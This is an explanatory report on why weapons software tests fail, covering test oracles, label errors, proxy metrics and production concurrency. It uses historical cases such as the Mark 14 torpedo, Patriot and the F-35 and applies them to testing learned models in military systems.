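# Recurring causes of weapons software test failures and how they transfer to AI

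## How weapons are tested and what counts as a test failure

Weapons testing is how a military finds out, before its troops depend on a weapon, whether the weapon does what its makers promised and would keep doing so in a war. Testing runs for years alongside design and manufacture, and officials use the results to decide whether to keep developing a weapon, how many to build and when to hand it to units. Much of what militaries test is software. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the US Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), says that software now drives weapon programs more than ever before.

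Weapons have repeatedly passed their tests and then failed in use, while others did badly in testing and went to the troops anyway. The same few causes recur across decades of these cases, and all of them are older than machine learning. It is less clear that the old remedies still work when a weapon contains a learned model, which is software whose behavior comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer.

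### From prototype to the field

In an invented example, an army wants a small drone that watches a road and identifies armored vehicles for the soldier operating it. A contractor designs and builds the drone. A program office, the military team that manages a weapon's development, budget and schedule, supervises the contractor and is accountable for meeting deadlines.

The developer or the program office runs the early tests, called developmental testing, to find and fix faults while the design can still change. Engineers check the camera on a bench, run the labeling software on stored video and fly a prototype over parked trucks. A fault found at this point should be welcome, because a redesign is still cheap.

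In operational testing, ordinary military users work with the weapon in realistic conditions so that evaluators can judge whether it works in combat. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets the current American rules for all the services. It covers several kinds of operational test, including early assessments of unfinished designs and follow-up tests of weapons already in service. The most important is initial operational testing. For that test, the services must use weapons that match those the factory will produce, with trained operators, under realistic combat conditions that include the threats and targets the weapon is likely to meet. They must also test the weapon from end to end, together with every other system it needs to do its job. For the drone, that means including the radio link and whatever headquarters receives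 its reports.

*Title 10* of the U.S. Code, the federal law on the armed forces, does not count an assessment as operational testing if it is based only on computer modeling, simulation or program documents. Separate live-fire tests cover how well a weapon destroys its target and how well a vehicle or aircraft survives a hit.

Because testing requires factory-standard articles, some weapons must be built before testing is finished. Congress allows for this with a small early run called low-rate initial production. Under a neighboring section of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the run should be the minimum needed to supply articles for operational testing, set up a production line and let output rise in an orderly way once testing succeeds. Officials set the quantity when they approve the weapon for full development, usually long before operational testing. The run may exceed 10% of the planned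 total, but the Secretary of Defense must then give Congress the reasons. For a planned purchase of 2,000 drones, this applies to any run of more than 200.

A major program may not move from low-rate to full production until initial operational testing is complete and the head of the Pentagon's test office has reported on it to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. Congress created the office, formally the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983. The report must give separate opinions on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that "the items or components actually tested are effective and suitable for combat". Roughly, a weapon is effective if it does its job against an enemy, and suitable if troops can keep it running and work with it in the field.

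Section 4171 requires the Secretary and the committees to have the report before full production begins. It does not prevent the department from buying a weapon that the report describes as ineffective.

Fielding, the handover to units that may take the weapon to war, is a separate decision that can come before the one on full production. If the department puts a weapon into operational use before deciding on full production, *Title 10* requires the director to report as soon as practicable afterwards. Under the department's 2024 instruction, an urgent program can field a weapon in less than two years and leave part of the assessment until after deployment. Programs on the middle tier, a route for rapid prototyping and fielding, hold an operational demonstration in place of initial operational testing, although the services must plan it to the same standard if the weapon will go straight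 into service. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports a concern from test office staff that the services could use this route to avoid some testing requirements.

Software has its own acquisition route, which requires programs to deliver a first working version within a year of receiving funds and new capabilities at least once a year after that. So a weapon that is mostly software may never have a final version to evaluate in one big test.

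### Written code and learned models

The drone's labeling software could be ordinary code, in which a programmer writes rules such as "if the vehicle has tracks and a turret and its outline is longer than a set number of meters, label it armored." The rules may well be wrong, but a tester can read them, find the one that mislabels a tracked excavator, and ask the programmer to fix it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) classes even rule-based AI as just software, to which standard software testing applies. Everything that past programs learned about testing code should carry over to it.

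Now suppose the drone carries a vehicle recognizer, a learned model that labels ground vehicles for the operator. Developers train it on examples instead of writing its rules. They collect many thousands of images, and people mark each one as a tank, a bus, a pickup and so on. A training program runs the images through the model, compares each label with the human mark, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the same mistake less likely. After many rounds, the developers stop, freeze the parameters and install the model on the drone. According to the guidebook, computer-vision models can have hundreds of millions of parameters, which generally have no straightforward interpretation. A tester who opens the model file will therefore not find a written rule for recognizing a tank by its turret.

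How well the drone's model recognizes objects depends on its training images, in ways that are hard to trace. If those images came from a dry country in summer, nobody knows how the model will label a snow-covered truck until someone tests it. This mismatch between training data and the data a model meets in use is called distribution shift. The drone may give no sign of a problem, since this kind of model usually produces a label even for images unlike those it was trained on.

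Because the recognizer has no rules to read, the tester has to show it a sample of vehicles, count the errors and infer how it will do on others. That inference can be unreliable because small changes in the input can change the output. The department's testing officials list this sensitivity, the opacity of some models and their dependence on training data among the reasons why comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. They say these features, along with frequent changes to the system, undermine a test team's ability to generalize from particular tests.

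To fix a model's trouble with snow, developers add snowy images and retrain it, which can change any of its parameters. The new version may handle snow but start to mislabel buses in summer. Changes to ordinary code can also break what used to work, so programmers repeat earlier tests after a change, a practice called regression testing. The case for repeating tests is stronger after retraining, because developers can't reason about the effects of changed parameters as programmers can about changed lines of code. Retraining also matters for the words "actually tested" in the statute, because an opinion on the version that flew in the spring does not obviously cover the version retrained in the autumn.

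Unless its designers built it to keep learning in service, the recognizer's model stays as fixed as any other program until somebody retrains it, while the world in front of the camera continues to change.

The army sets two requirements for the recognizer, both invented:

- It must find at least 90% of armored vehicles.
- It must mislabel as armored no more than 1% of civilian vehicles.

The first percentage counts only armored vehicles, and the second counts only civilian ones. The army needs both requirements, because a recognizer that called everything armored would meet the first. The two requirements also conflict. A typical model gives each vehicle a score, and developers choose the threshold above which it is labeled "armored". If they lower the threshold, the recognizer finds more tanks but also flags more buses.

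A recognizer that exactly meets both figures can still be wrong more often than its operator expects. Suppose the drone sees 1,000 vehicles in a day, of which 20 are armored and 980 are civilian. The recognizer finds 18 of the armored vehicles but also flags 1% of the civilian ones, or about 10. The operator sees about 28 "armored" labels, and more than a third of them are wrong.

### Three kinds of test failure

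When a recognizer fails a developmental test and its developers repair it, the test program has succeeded. The term "test failure" is better kept for cases where testing did not protect the people who relied on it. This can happen in three ways, each requiring a different fix.

A missed fault is one that was present in the weapon during testing but that the tests did not reveal. Suppose the army tests the recognizer only on clear days and it finds 94% of the armored vehicles, but in its first winter with a unit it finds 60%. The weakness was there during testing, and a test in snow would have exposed it. A fault introduced later by a retrained version is not a missed fault, because the original test could not have caught it and only a new test can. The distinction is less clear when an enemy invents a new kind of camouflage after the test. The model was already vulnerable to it, so this counts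 as a missed fault, though it may be unfair to blame the testers.

A program can also continue after a test finds a fault. Suppose operational testing shows that the recognizer finds 78% of armored vehicles when 90% is required, and officials still approve full production. More testing would add little, because the shortfall is already known. The decision may be defensible if units have nothing better and an enemy is close. It is much harder to defend if nobody tells the units about the shortfall, or if a promised repair never comes.

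Testers cannot always score a test. For example, a drone may fly over a road and label 400 vehicles when no one on the ground has recorded what those vehicles were. The tester here lacks a test oracle, meaning a way to know the right result. A requirement that the recognizer "reliably identify" armor also makes a test impossible to score, because two evaluators can look at the same data and disagree about whether the recognizer passed. These tests produce no verdict, but someone may later misread them as having found no fault.

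*Title 10* requires two opinions from the director, which help distinguish these cases. If a test can't be scored, the opinion on adequacy should be unfavorable. If testers find a fault, it should appear in the opinion on effectiveness or suitability. A missed fault is harder to identify, because both opinions may be favorable in good faith and the error is discovered only in use. These cases can also occur together in real programs. For example, a weapon can go to war with one fault that its testers reported and another that they missed.

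### The causes that recur

Five causes account for much of what goes wrong:

- Testing overlaps with production (acquisition officials call this concurrency), so that faults come to light in weapons the factory has already built.
- The people running a program are under pressure to pass, often on a schedule that works only if every test succeeds the first time.
- Test conditions are easier or tidier than those of war.
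- Nobody plays the enemy, so the weapon never meets jamming, decoys or camouflage.
- Testers leave out the other systems the weapon has to work with, or the people who will operate it.

The last three mostly produce missed faults. Overlap and pressure lead managers both to cut tests and to go ahead after bad results. GAO's *Best Practices* (2000) described both mechanisms and warned of "pressures to forego valuable tests to stay on schedule". It also advised against putting off component checks until full-system trials, and against setting budgets and deadlines without allowing for the time that testing takes. The department accepted both recommendations and revised its policies. It rejected a third, that a weapon should have to demonstrate a specified level of maturity before officials approve each major step.

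GAO made a similar complaint in its 2025 report. Programs start from optimistic assumptions about how the weapon will perform in testing, then run over budget and fall behind schedule when the tests reveal unknown faults. On this account, the trouble begins in the plan, well before testing. Unscorable tests fit the list less well, because many of them result from a requirement that nobody could have checked.

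### Why most of the cases are American

Most documented cases come from the United States because Congress made the Pentagon disclose test results, so their number is not evidence that American weapons fail more often than others. A 1971 law required the Pentagon to begin reporting operational test results to Congress, according to a history by the US National Academies. The Pentagon's test office later began publishing unclassified annual reports on major programs, and GAO publishes its own yearly assessment. Comparable documents from other countries are scarcer, and the main additional cases are British. The record also leans toward large programs, because the test office oversees those, and classified findings are mostly missing.

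Since 2025 the administration has called the Department of Defense the Department of War, but the annual defense authorization act still uses the older name (American Bar Association, 2026). The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's school for acquisition staff, lists the 2024 instruction on operational testing as a "DODI" and an April 2026 instruction on acquisition as a "DOWI".

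On July 30, 2026, the director of the test office restricted 25 years of unclassified annual reports to readers with a military access card, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The department says it did this because adversaries could use AI to compile scattered unclassified facts into detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities. That concern has some merit, given how specific some of the findings are. But Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) notes that the law requires the office to post the annual reports online, and Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to the Secretary that publication helps get critical faults fixed before they injure or kill service members. The watchdog group POGO (2026) has since posted an archive of the withdrawn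 reports, so the older findings are still publicly available.

The test office's future findings may be less thorough. Its staff fell from 126 to 30 after cuts that the Secretary ordered in May 2025, The Straits Times reported. The office had 173 programs on its oversight list that year. Its remaining staff told GAO that the loss of people and expertise makes weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented operational shortfalls.

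## Writing requirements that a test can check

Testers can document a shortfall only if someone has written down what the weapon should do in terms that a test can check. Programs set these requirements near the start, often years before the first trial. Even a numerical requirement, such as the recognizer's 90%, doesn't specify how testers will determine which vehicles were armored. Under the Department of Defense's guidebook on testing AI, testers should confirm that a requirement is testable in principle and that they could run a workable test program to evaluate it.

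### The test oracle

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a research review, divides a test into four parts: an input, the program, the output, and the oracle, which decides whether the output is correct. Its example is a program that identifies leap years. Given the year 1900, the program correctly answers that it was not a leap year, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. A tester who believes that every fourth year is a leap year will mark this answer as a fault.

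An oracle can therefore fail a correct result or pass a wrong one. Software engineers can rarely rule out both errors, according to *A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026). Passing a wrong result is more dangerous in a weapon, because developers will dispute a failure they think is unfair, but nobody has much reason to investigate a pass.

In weapons testing, the oracle is often an instrument, such as a range camera or a pressure gauge. If the instrument has the same error as the weapon, the weapon will pass no matter how often testers repeat the test. This happened to the US Navy before the Second World War.

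### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the U.S. Navy's newest submarine torpedo in 1941. A crew set its running depth before firing so that it would strike the hull or pass just under the keel, where a magnetic exploder was supposed to set off the warhead. The torpedo ran about ten feet deeper than the crew set it. The navy had fired it extensively at its range in Newport, Rhode Island, and the logs showed no such error.

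The torpedo measured its depth by water pressure. Pressure rises steadily with depth in still water, but water flowing past a fast torpedo lowers the pressure on parts of its skin. The depth sensor sat in one of these low-pressure zones near the tail, so it read too shallow and the control gear steered the torpedo down. Newport checked the depth with a recorder in the torpedo's practice head, which also worked by water pressure. The Naval Submarine League explains that the recorder sat at a point where the flow lowered the pressure by almost the same amount, so the two readings agreed even though both were wrong. The recorder would have passed a test in a tank of still water, because the error appeared only in motion and grew with the square of the speed.

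The error was harder to find because torpedoes were expensive. One was worth about $10,000 during the Depression, roughly as much as a fighter aircraft without its engine, so testers avoided anything that might destroy one. They fitted practice heads filled with liquid, which the torpedo expelled at the end of its run so that it would float up for recovery. ibiblio's *Torpedoes*, a chapter from a history of the Bureau of Ordnance, the navy office responsible for weapons, says these heads behaved much like the real warhead for years. Then the bureau increased the explosive charge from 507 to 668 pounds, and the practice heads no longer matched the warhead. In fleet exercises, crews set torpedoes to pass under the target ship to protect both the ship and the torpedo, and nobody measured how far under they went.

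Newport could check independently by firing a torpedo through a net and seeing where it went through. But nets didn't hang straight in a current, and the work was slow and expensive. When the net and recorder results differed, officials believed the recorder. In 1938, in 90 feet of water off California, a destroyer command watched torpedoes surface with mud on their practice heads, but the bureau's investigator gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance or rough handling.

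Newport's tests in October 1941 suggested an error of four feet, but the bureau did not tell the submarine force as a whole until April 1942. In June, Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded American submarines in the southwest Pacific, ordered his own test without the bureau's specific approval, according to the Naval Submarine League. His staff strung a fishing net across a bay at Albany, Australia, and a submarine fired three torpedoes through it. The torpedoes ran an average of 11 feet too deep, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia. The bureau rejected the result, and Lockwood repeated the test in July. On August 1, after the head of the navy intervened, the bureau told the fleet of a ten-foot error. By the time of Lockwood's tests, Pacific Fleet submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes, about a year's production, according to the Naval History and Heritage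 Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*.

A fishing net measures depth less precisely than a recorder, but the flow of water over a torpedo's skin does not affect it. The net's independence mattered more than its precision, and the same holds when testing a weapon that contains a learned model. Knowing about a fault is also useful before anyone can explain it. Once captains knew the size of the error, they set their torpedoes shallower and got good results while the bureau was still looking for the causes.

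The depth error had also hidden other faults. When a torpedo passed far below a ship, nobody could tell whether its magnetic exploder would have worked. The exploder's performance depended on the angle of the earth's magnetic field, which is steep at Newport and nearly flat close to the magnetic equator. After crews disabled the magnetic feature, they found that a square hit at full speed could bend the contact exploder's guide pins and keep the torpedo from detonating. The navy needed a separate, checkable requirement for each part whose failure could hide another's, because a requirement to "hit and sink the target" could not have separated these faults. The German navy had almost the same set of faults.

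### Counting Patriot's hits

The US Army had too little evidence of how well Patriot, a ground-based air-defense system, performed in the 1991 Gulf War, when it fired interceptors at Iraqi versions of the Soviet Scud missile. On February 15, President George H. W. Bush declared that Patriot had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds (*New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*, The Christian Science Monitor, 1992). The army's official success rate then fell from 96% in March 1991 to 69% in May and 59% in April 1992, according to *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), a review by members of a panel appointed by the American Physical Society. Patriot had engaged about 44 Scuds, meaning its crews launched at least one interceptor at each.

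Patriot units did not routinely run data recorders, apparently because the army feared the devices would cause malfunctions. Crews could print some radar data by pressing a button, but seldom did so during an attack. The army relied instead on indirect evidence. Patriot's computer displayed a "probable kill" when an interceptor detonated near the target's predicted position. But the fuse could go off at up to six times the distance needed for a likely kill, according to the House Committee on Governmental Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System*. The army also treated a lack of damage on the ground as a sign of success, even though some units never searched for damage and many Scuds fell in desert, sea or thinly populated areas.

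*Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992) presented the congressional auditors' findings on an early version of the army's claim, which put success at about 70%. The claim had two main sources. One was a spreadsheet that an army office had compiled from telephone calls to keep itself informed. In several entries, operators reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched missiles. The other was a draft report based on one engineer's 24 days of work in Saudi Arabia. He reached the sites days or weeks after the impacts, when crews had often filled the craters and removed the debris. The draft described an object in one photograph as a disabled warhead, but it was a fuel tank.

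Assessors also defined success differently. Hildreth's (1992) *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* explains that the army scored a "mission kill" if Patriot diverted a Scud and the defended area suffered no significant damage. An Israeli assessment counted any explosion on the ground as a failure, so the same Scud could count as a success under one definition and a failure under the other.

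The army then revised its analysis and claimed high confidence that it had destroyed the warhead in 25% of engagements, or about 11 Scuds. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (September 1992) found strong evidence, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it, for about 9%, or four Scuds. For the other 16%, the evidence might be a radar track that showed an interceptor passing close by. The report concluded that nobody had the data to say how well Patriot had done. The 9% is only the share for which the army had good evidence, so Patriot's true success rate could be higher.

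Even a dud warhead on the ground was weak evidence that Patriot had disabled it, because some Scuds that Patriot had not engaged also broke up and landed as duds. Charles Zraket, a former president of the research company MITRE, told the House committee that Israeli and Saudi cities would have suffered far more destruction if nothing had stopped the warheads. His argument is weaker because some warheads failed without being engaged, but it could still be right.

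Two MIT researchers, Theodore Postol and George Lewis, tried to use television footage as another oracle. GAO rejected the method in *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) because news cameras recorded 30 frames a second, against 120 to 250 for the cameras used in Patriot tests, and the missiles could move up to 70 meters relative to each other between images. Sullivan and colleagues disagreed in their review. Patriot had to burst within 5 to 10 meters of a Scud to destroy it, and Postol and Lewis counted a clear miss only when the burst appeared at least three frames' worth of travel away. Postol and Lewis found 26 to 28 failures in the 27 to 29 engagements they could score, while the army reported 18 failures in all 44. One of the review's six authors supported the basic method but had reservations about whether Postol and Lewis had correctly picked out the warhead among the debris.

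The review has the better of this argument. A slow camera can't confirm a hit, but it can reveal a miss of hundreds of meters, and that is enough to test a claim of near-perfect success. An army that fields the vehicle recognizer could avoid such a dispute by deciding beforehand what evidence will settle whether a label was right, and by having the drone save each image with its time and position. (Patriot's shootdowns of allied aircraft in 2003 raise a different problem, that of crews working with automation.)

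### When examples replace the rule

Some tasks that a military might give a learned model are harder to check than a torpedo's depth or a warhead's fate, which a better instrument could establish. If the requirement is to "recognize a combatant," a man in civilian clothes with a rifle may be a fighter or a farmer guarding his animals, and a soldier who surrenders stops being a lawful target while wearing the same uniform. If the requirement is to "use proportionate force," the law of armed conflict forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage, but no formula converts one into the other.

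Since programmers can't write a complete rule for either task, developers would train a model on labeled examples, as with the vehicle recognizer. The examples then serve as the specification and the human labels as the oracle. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) attributes the difficulty of finding oracles to properties that are hard to specify formally and often require specialist knowledge.

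A specification made of examples doesn't cover cases that are missing from the examples. If no image shows a soldier surrendering, nobody has specified how the model should label one. Written requirements have gaps too, but a lawyer can notice that surrender is missing from ten pages of text much more easily than from 50,000 images.

Labelers also disagree. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume that a software system has a single true oracle, since engineers may differ about the right result. Somebody could settle a disagreement about a vehicle by looking inside it, but the fact that decides whether a person is a combatant may lie outside the picture. Two experienced officers may disagree about proportionality even when they have the same facts. A majority vote yields one label and discards the fact that the case was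 disputed.

It is worth recording which test labels are disputed. *TamilEOT* (2026) labels recordings of Tamil telephone speech for whether a speaker has finished talking, and records whether two sources of each label agreed. It estimates that 99.3% of labels were right where the sources agreed and 93.5% where they did not. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) adds that items with no stable best answer may still be usable in training, where the noise averages out, but make poor test items. Testers could therefore score the disputed cases separately. They would then have to state that the main score covers only the clear cases, and the disputed ones may be where a soldier most needs help.

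### What wrong labels do to a 1% limit

Suppose the army tests its recognizer on 1,000 images that people labeled as armored vehicles and 1,000 that they labeled as civilian vehicles, and 30 labels in each group (3%) are wrong. A perfect recognizer will disagree with all 60 wrong labels and score 97%.

The army required the recognizer to mislabel no more than 1% of civilian vehicles as armored. The perfect recognizer calls 30 of the 1,000 images labeled civilian armored, so its measured false alarm rate is 3% and it fails. A second recognizer, which exactly meets both army requirements, also fails. A third, which has learned the labelers' mistakes and makes no others, passes even though it mislabels 3% of the civilian vehicles.

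| Recognizer | True false alarms | Measured false alarms | Result against the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 3.0% | Fails |
| Finds 90% of armored vehicles, mislabels 1% of civilian ones | 1% | about 3.7% | Fails |
| Repeats the labelers' mistakes | 3% | 0% | Passes |

The third recognizer has the same problem as the Mark 14, with labels in place of the depth recorder. This problem could easily arise if one team with a misconception about some vehicle labeled both the training and test images.

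An error rate of 3% is plausible. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten test sets. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, reports wrong or uncertain labels on 11.8% of test pages. As models improve, wrong labels can account for much of their apparent error. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that for the five most accurate models on the image test ImageNet-Hard, between 42% and 48% of the errors fell on images that reviewers or automated judges had flagged as mislabeled. Military testers might easily create the same problem by building a hard test from images that earlier models got wrong, because this also selects images whose labels were wrong.

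Label error matters less when a model's accuracy is well below that of the labels. TamilEOT estimates its label accuracy at about 97.1%, but its best model reached only 86.13%, so label error was not yet limiting the measurement. The same labels would limit a test of whether a model meets a 1% error requirement, because about 2.9% of them are wrong.

The army also can't just subtract 3% from the result. If it knows only that between 2% and 4% of the labels are wrong, a measured rate of 4% could come from an excellent recognizer or from one that exceeds the limit. In this example, people could easily recheck every image on which the recognizer and the label disagree, but they would miss the images where both are wrong in the same way. Software that searches for bad labels has a related weakness, because it may rely on a model trained on the same labels it is checking. In the document collection,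 such software found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels.

The army could check the recognizer against an independent record, as the fishing net did for the torpedo. Testers could drive known vehicles past the drone and log each one's type, time and position. Each label would then come from the person who chose the vehicle, not from the image. This costs far more than labeling stored pictures, so the army might use it for a smaller set that decides the 1% question. The army would also have to keep those images from the developers, since a model's score on images it was trained on is weak evidence of how it will do on new ones.

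### Meeting the measure and missing the point

Even perfect labels capture only what someone chose to measure. The army wants its patrols to avoid ambushes and its gunners not to fire on buses, but it measures how often a model labels vehicles correctly. That score is a proxy for a goal that is harder to measure. Patriot's "probable kill" was also a proxy, because it recorded only that a fuse had fired. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that technical measures may not reflect performance in operations and recommends that program offices keep revising their measures with testers and operators.

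Learned models make this older problem worse because training favors whatever raises the score, even if nobody tries to cheat. If the developers photographed all the tanks on a muddy training area and all the civilian trucks on paved streets, a model could score well by detecting mud. It would meet both requirements in any test with images from the same places, then fail when a tank drove down a street.

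Tests of language models can also measure something other than what was intended. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* describes a benchmark that pairs a "correct" answer, forced to be short, with a detailed answer that contains a planted error. The short answer can have so little detail that the flawed one is more useful to the user, but the benchmark still counts preferring the flawed answer as a mistake.

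### Partial remedies

Without a complete oracle, testers can still find errors through differential testing, in which they give the same input to several systems and look for differences. Suppose that three contractors' recognizers label 10,000 unmarked images and disagree on 600. At least one recognizer is wrong on each of the 600, so people can concentrate on those. *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) counts this method among the most influential partial oracles. Differential testing works best against a trusted reference. *Testing Medical Rules Web Services in Practice* (2024) suggests comparing a medical rule-checking service with a reference version, which is feasible because the rules should be standardized. No such reference exists for recognizing armor. The contractors may also have trained on the same public images, so all three recognizers could share mistakes on the other 9,400.

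Metamorphic testing changes a system's input in a way that should not alter the answer, such as mirroring an image or dimming it slightly, and checks that the label stays the same. If mirroring 500 images changes 40 labels, at least 40 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, and the tester can tell this without knowing what the vehicles were. The method suits drones because it can be immensely difficult to judge whether their behavior is correct, as *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) discusses. But the test misses errors that are consistent, so a recognizer that called every vehicle a bus would pass. Someone also has to decide which changes should not alter the answer. A slight blur may make no difference for a truck but erase the rifle that distinguishes one person from another.

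A third remedy is to put ordinary code around the learned model to limit what it can do while running. The code might stop the drone from labeling anything outside a mapped area or any vehicle that occupies too few pixels. Programmers can state these limits exactly, and testers can check them by established methods. But the limits help only with dangers that someone can write down, and they depend on sensors that may be wrong. A cap on warhead size, for example, does not make force proportionate, since even a small warhead can be excessive beside a crowded clinic.

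Finally, the army can state the conditions in which it permits use and test the weapon under those conditions. The requirement for the recognizer might read: "In daylight and without snow, from 100 to 300 meters above a road, the recognizer shall find at least 90% of armored vehicles and mislabel no more than 1% of civilian vehicles, scored against a log of vehicles that the testers drove past." A test can check every part of that requirement. However, the drone would not be certified for winter use, and units under pressure may fly it in winter anyway.

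The army could not turn "use proportionate force" into a similarly testable requirement. It could test whether a weapon stays within limits that a commander has set, or how often its recommendations match those of a panel of experienced officers, but neither test would establish that the force was proportionate. Until someone can say how to establish that, the army should not make proportionality a requirement and accept a test score as proof that the weapon meets it.

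## Scheduling tests before production and before updates

A test that checks the right requirement can still come too late. Suppose the factory builds the army's drone at five units a month while testing continues. If testers discover in month 6 that the camera mount shakes, the army has 30 drones to repair, compared with 120 if they discover it in month 24. Suppose also that fitting a better mount costs $500 on the production line and $6,000 on a finished drone, which must be recalled, opened and rechecked. The later discovery then costs an extra $495,000 for the additional 90 drones.

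Delaying production until testing ends would avoid the refit but leave units without drones for two years. Programs therefore often accept some overlap between the two, called concurrency. Glass (1988) classed 13 of 31 major American programs as highly concurrent in *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office.

### Why programs accept the overlap

Urgency is the usual reason for starting production before testing ends. In the 1960s, officials approved production of the Pershing I missile more than two years before its field tests began, and the missile met its most important goals without significant cost increases or delays. The same approach went badly with the Division Air Defense gun, or DIVAD, which the army wanted for shooting down aircraft attacking its ground forces. Production began well before testing ended, and the tests raised doubts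 about the gun's performance, especially at long range. The program ended in August 1985, after the army had bought 146 guns.

Managers also want to keep a production line running, because a factory or design office without work loses skilled people, and sometimes tools, that it may never get back. Acquisition officials gave this reason in *Design Build Concurrency* (Birchler, Groo and Christle, 2009), a study for the US Navy by the research center CNA. Waiting can even add risk, because a supplier may stop making a part that has already passed its tests, and the program must then switch to a newer, less proven one.

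Fear of cancellation also gives managers a reason to start production before the hardest tests. According to Glass, few programs are canceled once officials have approved low-rate production, and contractors may favor overlap because it gets the government to commit production money sooner. Levin (2003), then a director at GAO, contrasted commercial firms, where testing can help a product succeed, with the Pentagon, where testing may endanger the program. Overlap adopted for this reason often comes with a success-oriented schedule, which works only if every test passes the first time.

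### The F-35

GAO objected early to the schedule for the F-35, a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds for the US military and allied countries. Michael Sullivan, who directed GAO's work on acquisition, told a House subcommittee that similar plans had led to cost overruns and delays on other programs because their designs were immature (*Raising a Concurrency Concern*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

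By 2017 the F-35's combat software was late, and program officials expected to need five more months of developmental testing. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2017) called this optimistic because the officials had based it on the test points they hoped to complete rather than the pace of past flights. It warned that delays could add more than $1 billion to the cost of finishing development. A year later, officials planned to leave some critical faults until after the decision on full-rate production, although Pentagon policy generally calls for fixing them first. They told the auditors that it was reasonable to resolve some of them during production, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2018).

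F-35 production continued before testing was complete. In 2022 the program was acquiring up to 152 jets a year, Defense One (2022) reported, and Defense News described the possible effect on the whole fleet in *One-third of F-35s could be delivered before operational testing is complete*. In 2023 a late simulator was still delaying the final tests while output exceeded 125 jets a year, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2023). Initial operational testing ended that September, and officials approved full-rate production in March 2024. Until then, the law limiting the F-35 to low-rate production had still allowed it to become one of the largest aircraft programs in the world.

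The cost of refitting early F-35s is hard to put in one figure. The Pentagon's estimates of concurrency costs, which it has given to Congress, cover changes to early jets that testing or new engineering analysis made necessary. They leave out planned upgrades and the one-time cost of engineering each fix. POGO's *21 Billion Worth of F-35 Concurrency Orphans* warned that the services could be stuck with early jets that were less than fully capable. The $21 billion in the title is the cost of buying such jets, rather than refitting them. A jet that is never refitted adds nothing to the refit bill, although the services have still paid for an aircraft that can't do its full job.

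Production and testing overlapped again during an upgrade called Technology Refresh 3, or TR-3, which gives the jet new main computers, memory and cockpit displays that later weapons and sensors need. The factory began building jets with the new computers before their software worked. Testing problems stopped deliveries for about a year, and finished jets went into storage. To resume deliveries, the program disabled some combat functions that older jets already had, and the services agreed to accept aircraft with this reduced software.

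By the end of September 2025, the services had received 812 F-35s, including 158 with the new computers, and none of the 158 was ready for combat, according to the latest public report from the Pentagon test office, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Lockheed Martin planned to start delivering combat-capable versions in 2026, three years late, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO: 'Action Needed' to Solve F-35 Block 4 Issues*. Testing accounted for only part of the delay, since GAO also blamed supply chain shortages for late aircraft and engines. Block 4, the wider modernization effort, was more than $6 billion over budget and at least five years behind schedule, according to AVweb's *F-35 Continues to Face Major Delays*.

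The older jets had trouble with updates too. The program planned four iterations of one software version and needed seven, then planned three for the next version and needed eight. It also planned three for the latest version, 30R08, and had made at least 13 by the time of the report. The first two versions took 13 months from first test flight to release, while 30R08 had taken more than 45 months and still had not reached ordinary squadrons. Operational testers halted their work on 30R08 in February 2024 because of critical faults and unstable software, and began dedicated testing only in September 2025.

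In fiscal 2025, the operational testers filed 17 deficiency reports on 30R08, six of them in the most severe category. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E took this as a sign of inadequate integration and regression testing.

### Whether overlap predicts cost growth and delay

The F-35 is only one program, and a large one, so Glass looked for a general pattern in 14 weapons that entered full-scale development in the 1970s and later reached service. He measured overlap as the share of initial operational testing time that planners had scheduled for after production approval. A program approved five months into 20 months of testing would score 75%.

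| Overlap | Average share of testing after approval | Unit cost as a share of the original estimate | Delay as a share of planned program length |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (4 programs) | 79% | 288% | 49% |
| Medium (5 programs) | 45% | 233% | 71% |
| Low (5 programs) | 15% | 193% | 59% |

Cost growth tended to rise with overlap, but delay had almost no relation to it. The correlation between overlap and cost growth was 0.38, so overlap accounted for about 14% of the variation in cost growth. The correlation between overlap and delay was 0.12.

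Even the cost result is fragile. With only 14 programs, a correlation of 0.38 or stronger in either direction would occur by chance nearly one time in five if no relationship existed. Without the Copperhead artillery shell, which cost more than five times its estimate, the high-overlap group's average falls to 208%, below the medium group's, although the correlation across all the programs drops only to about 0.33.

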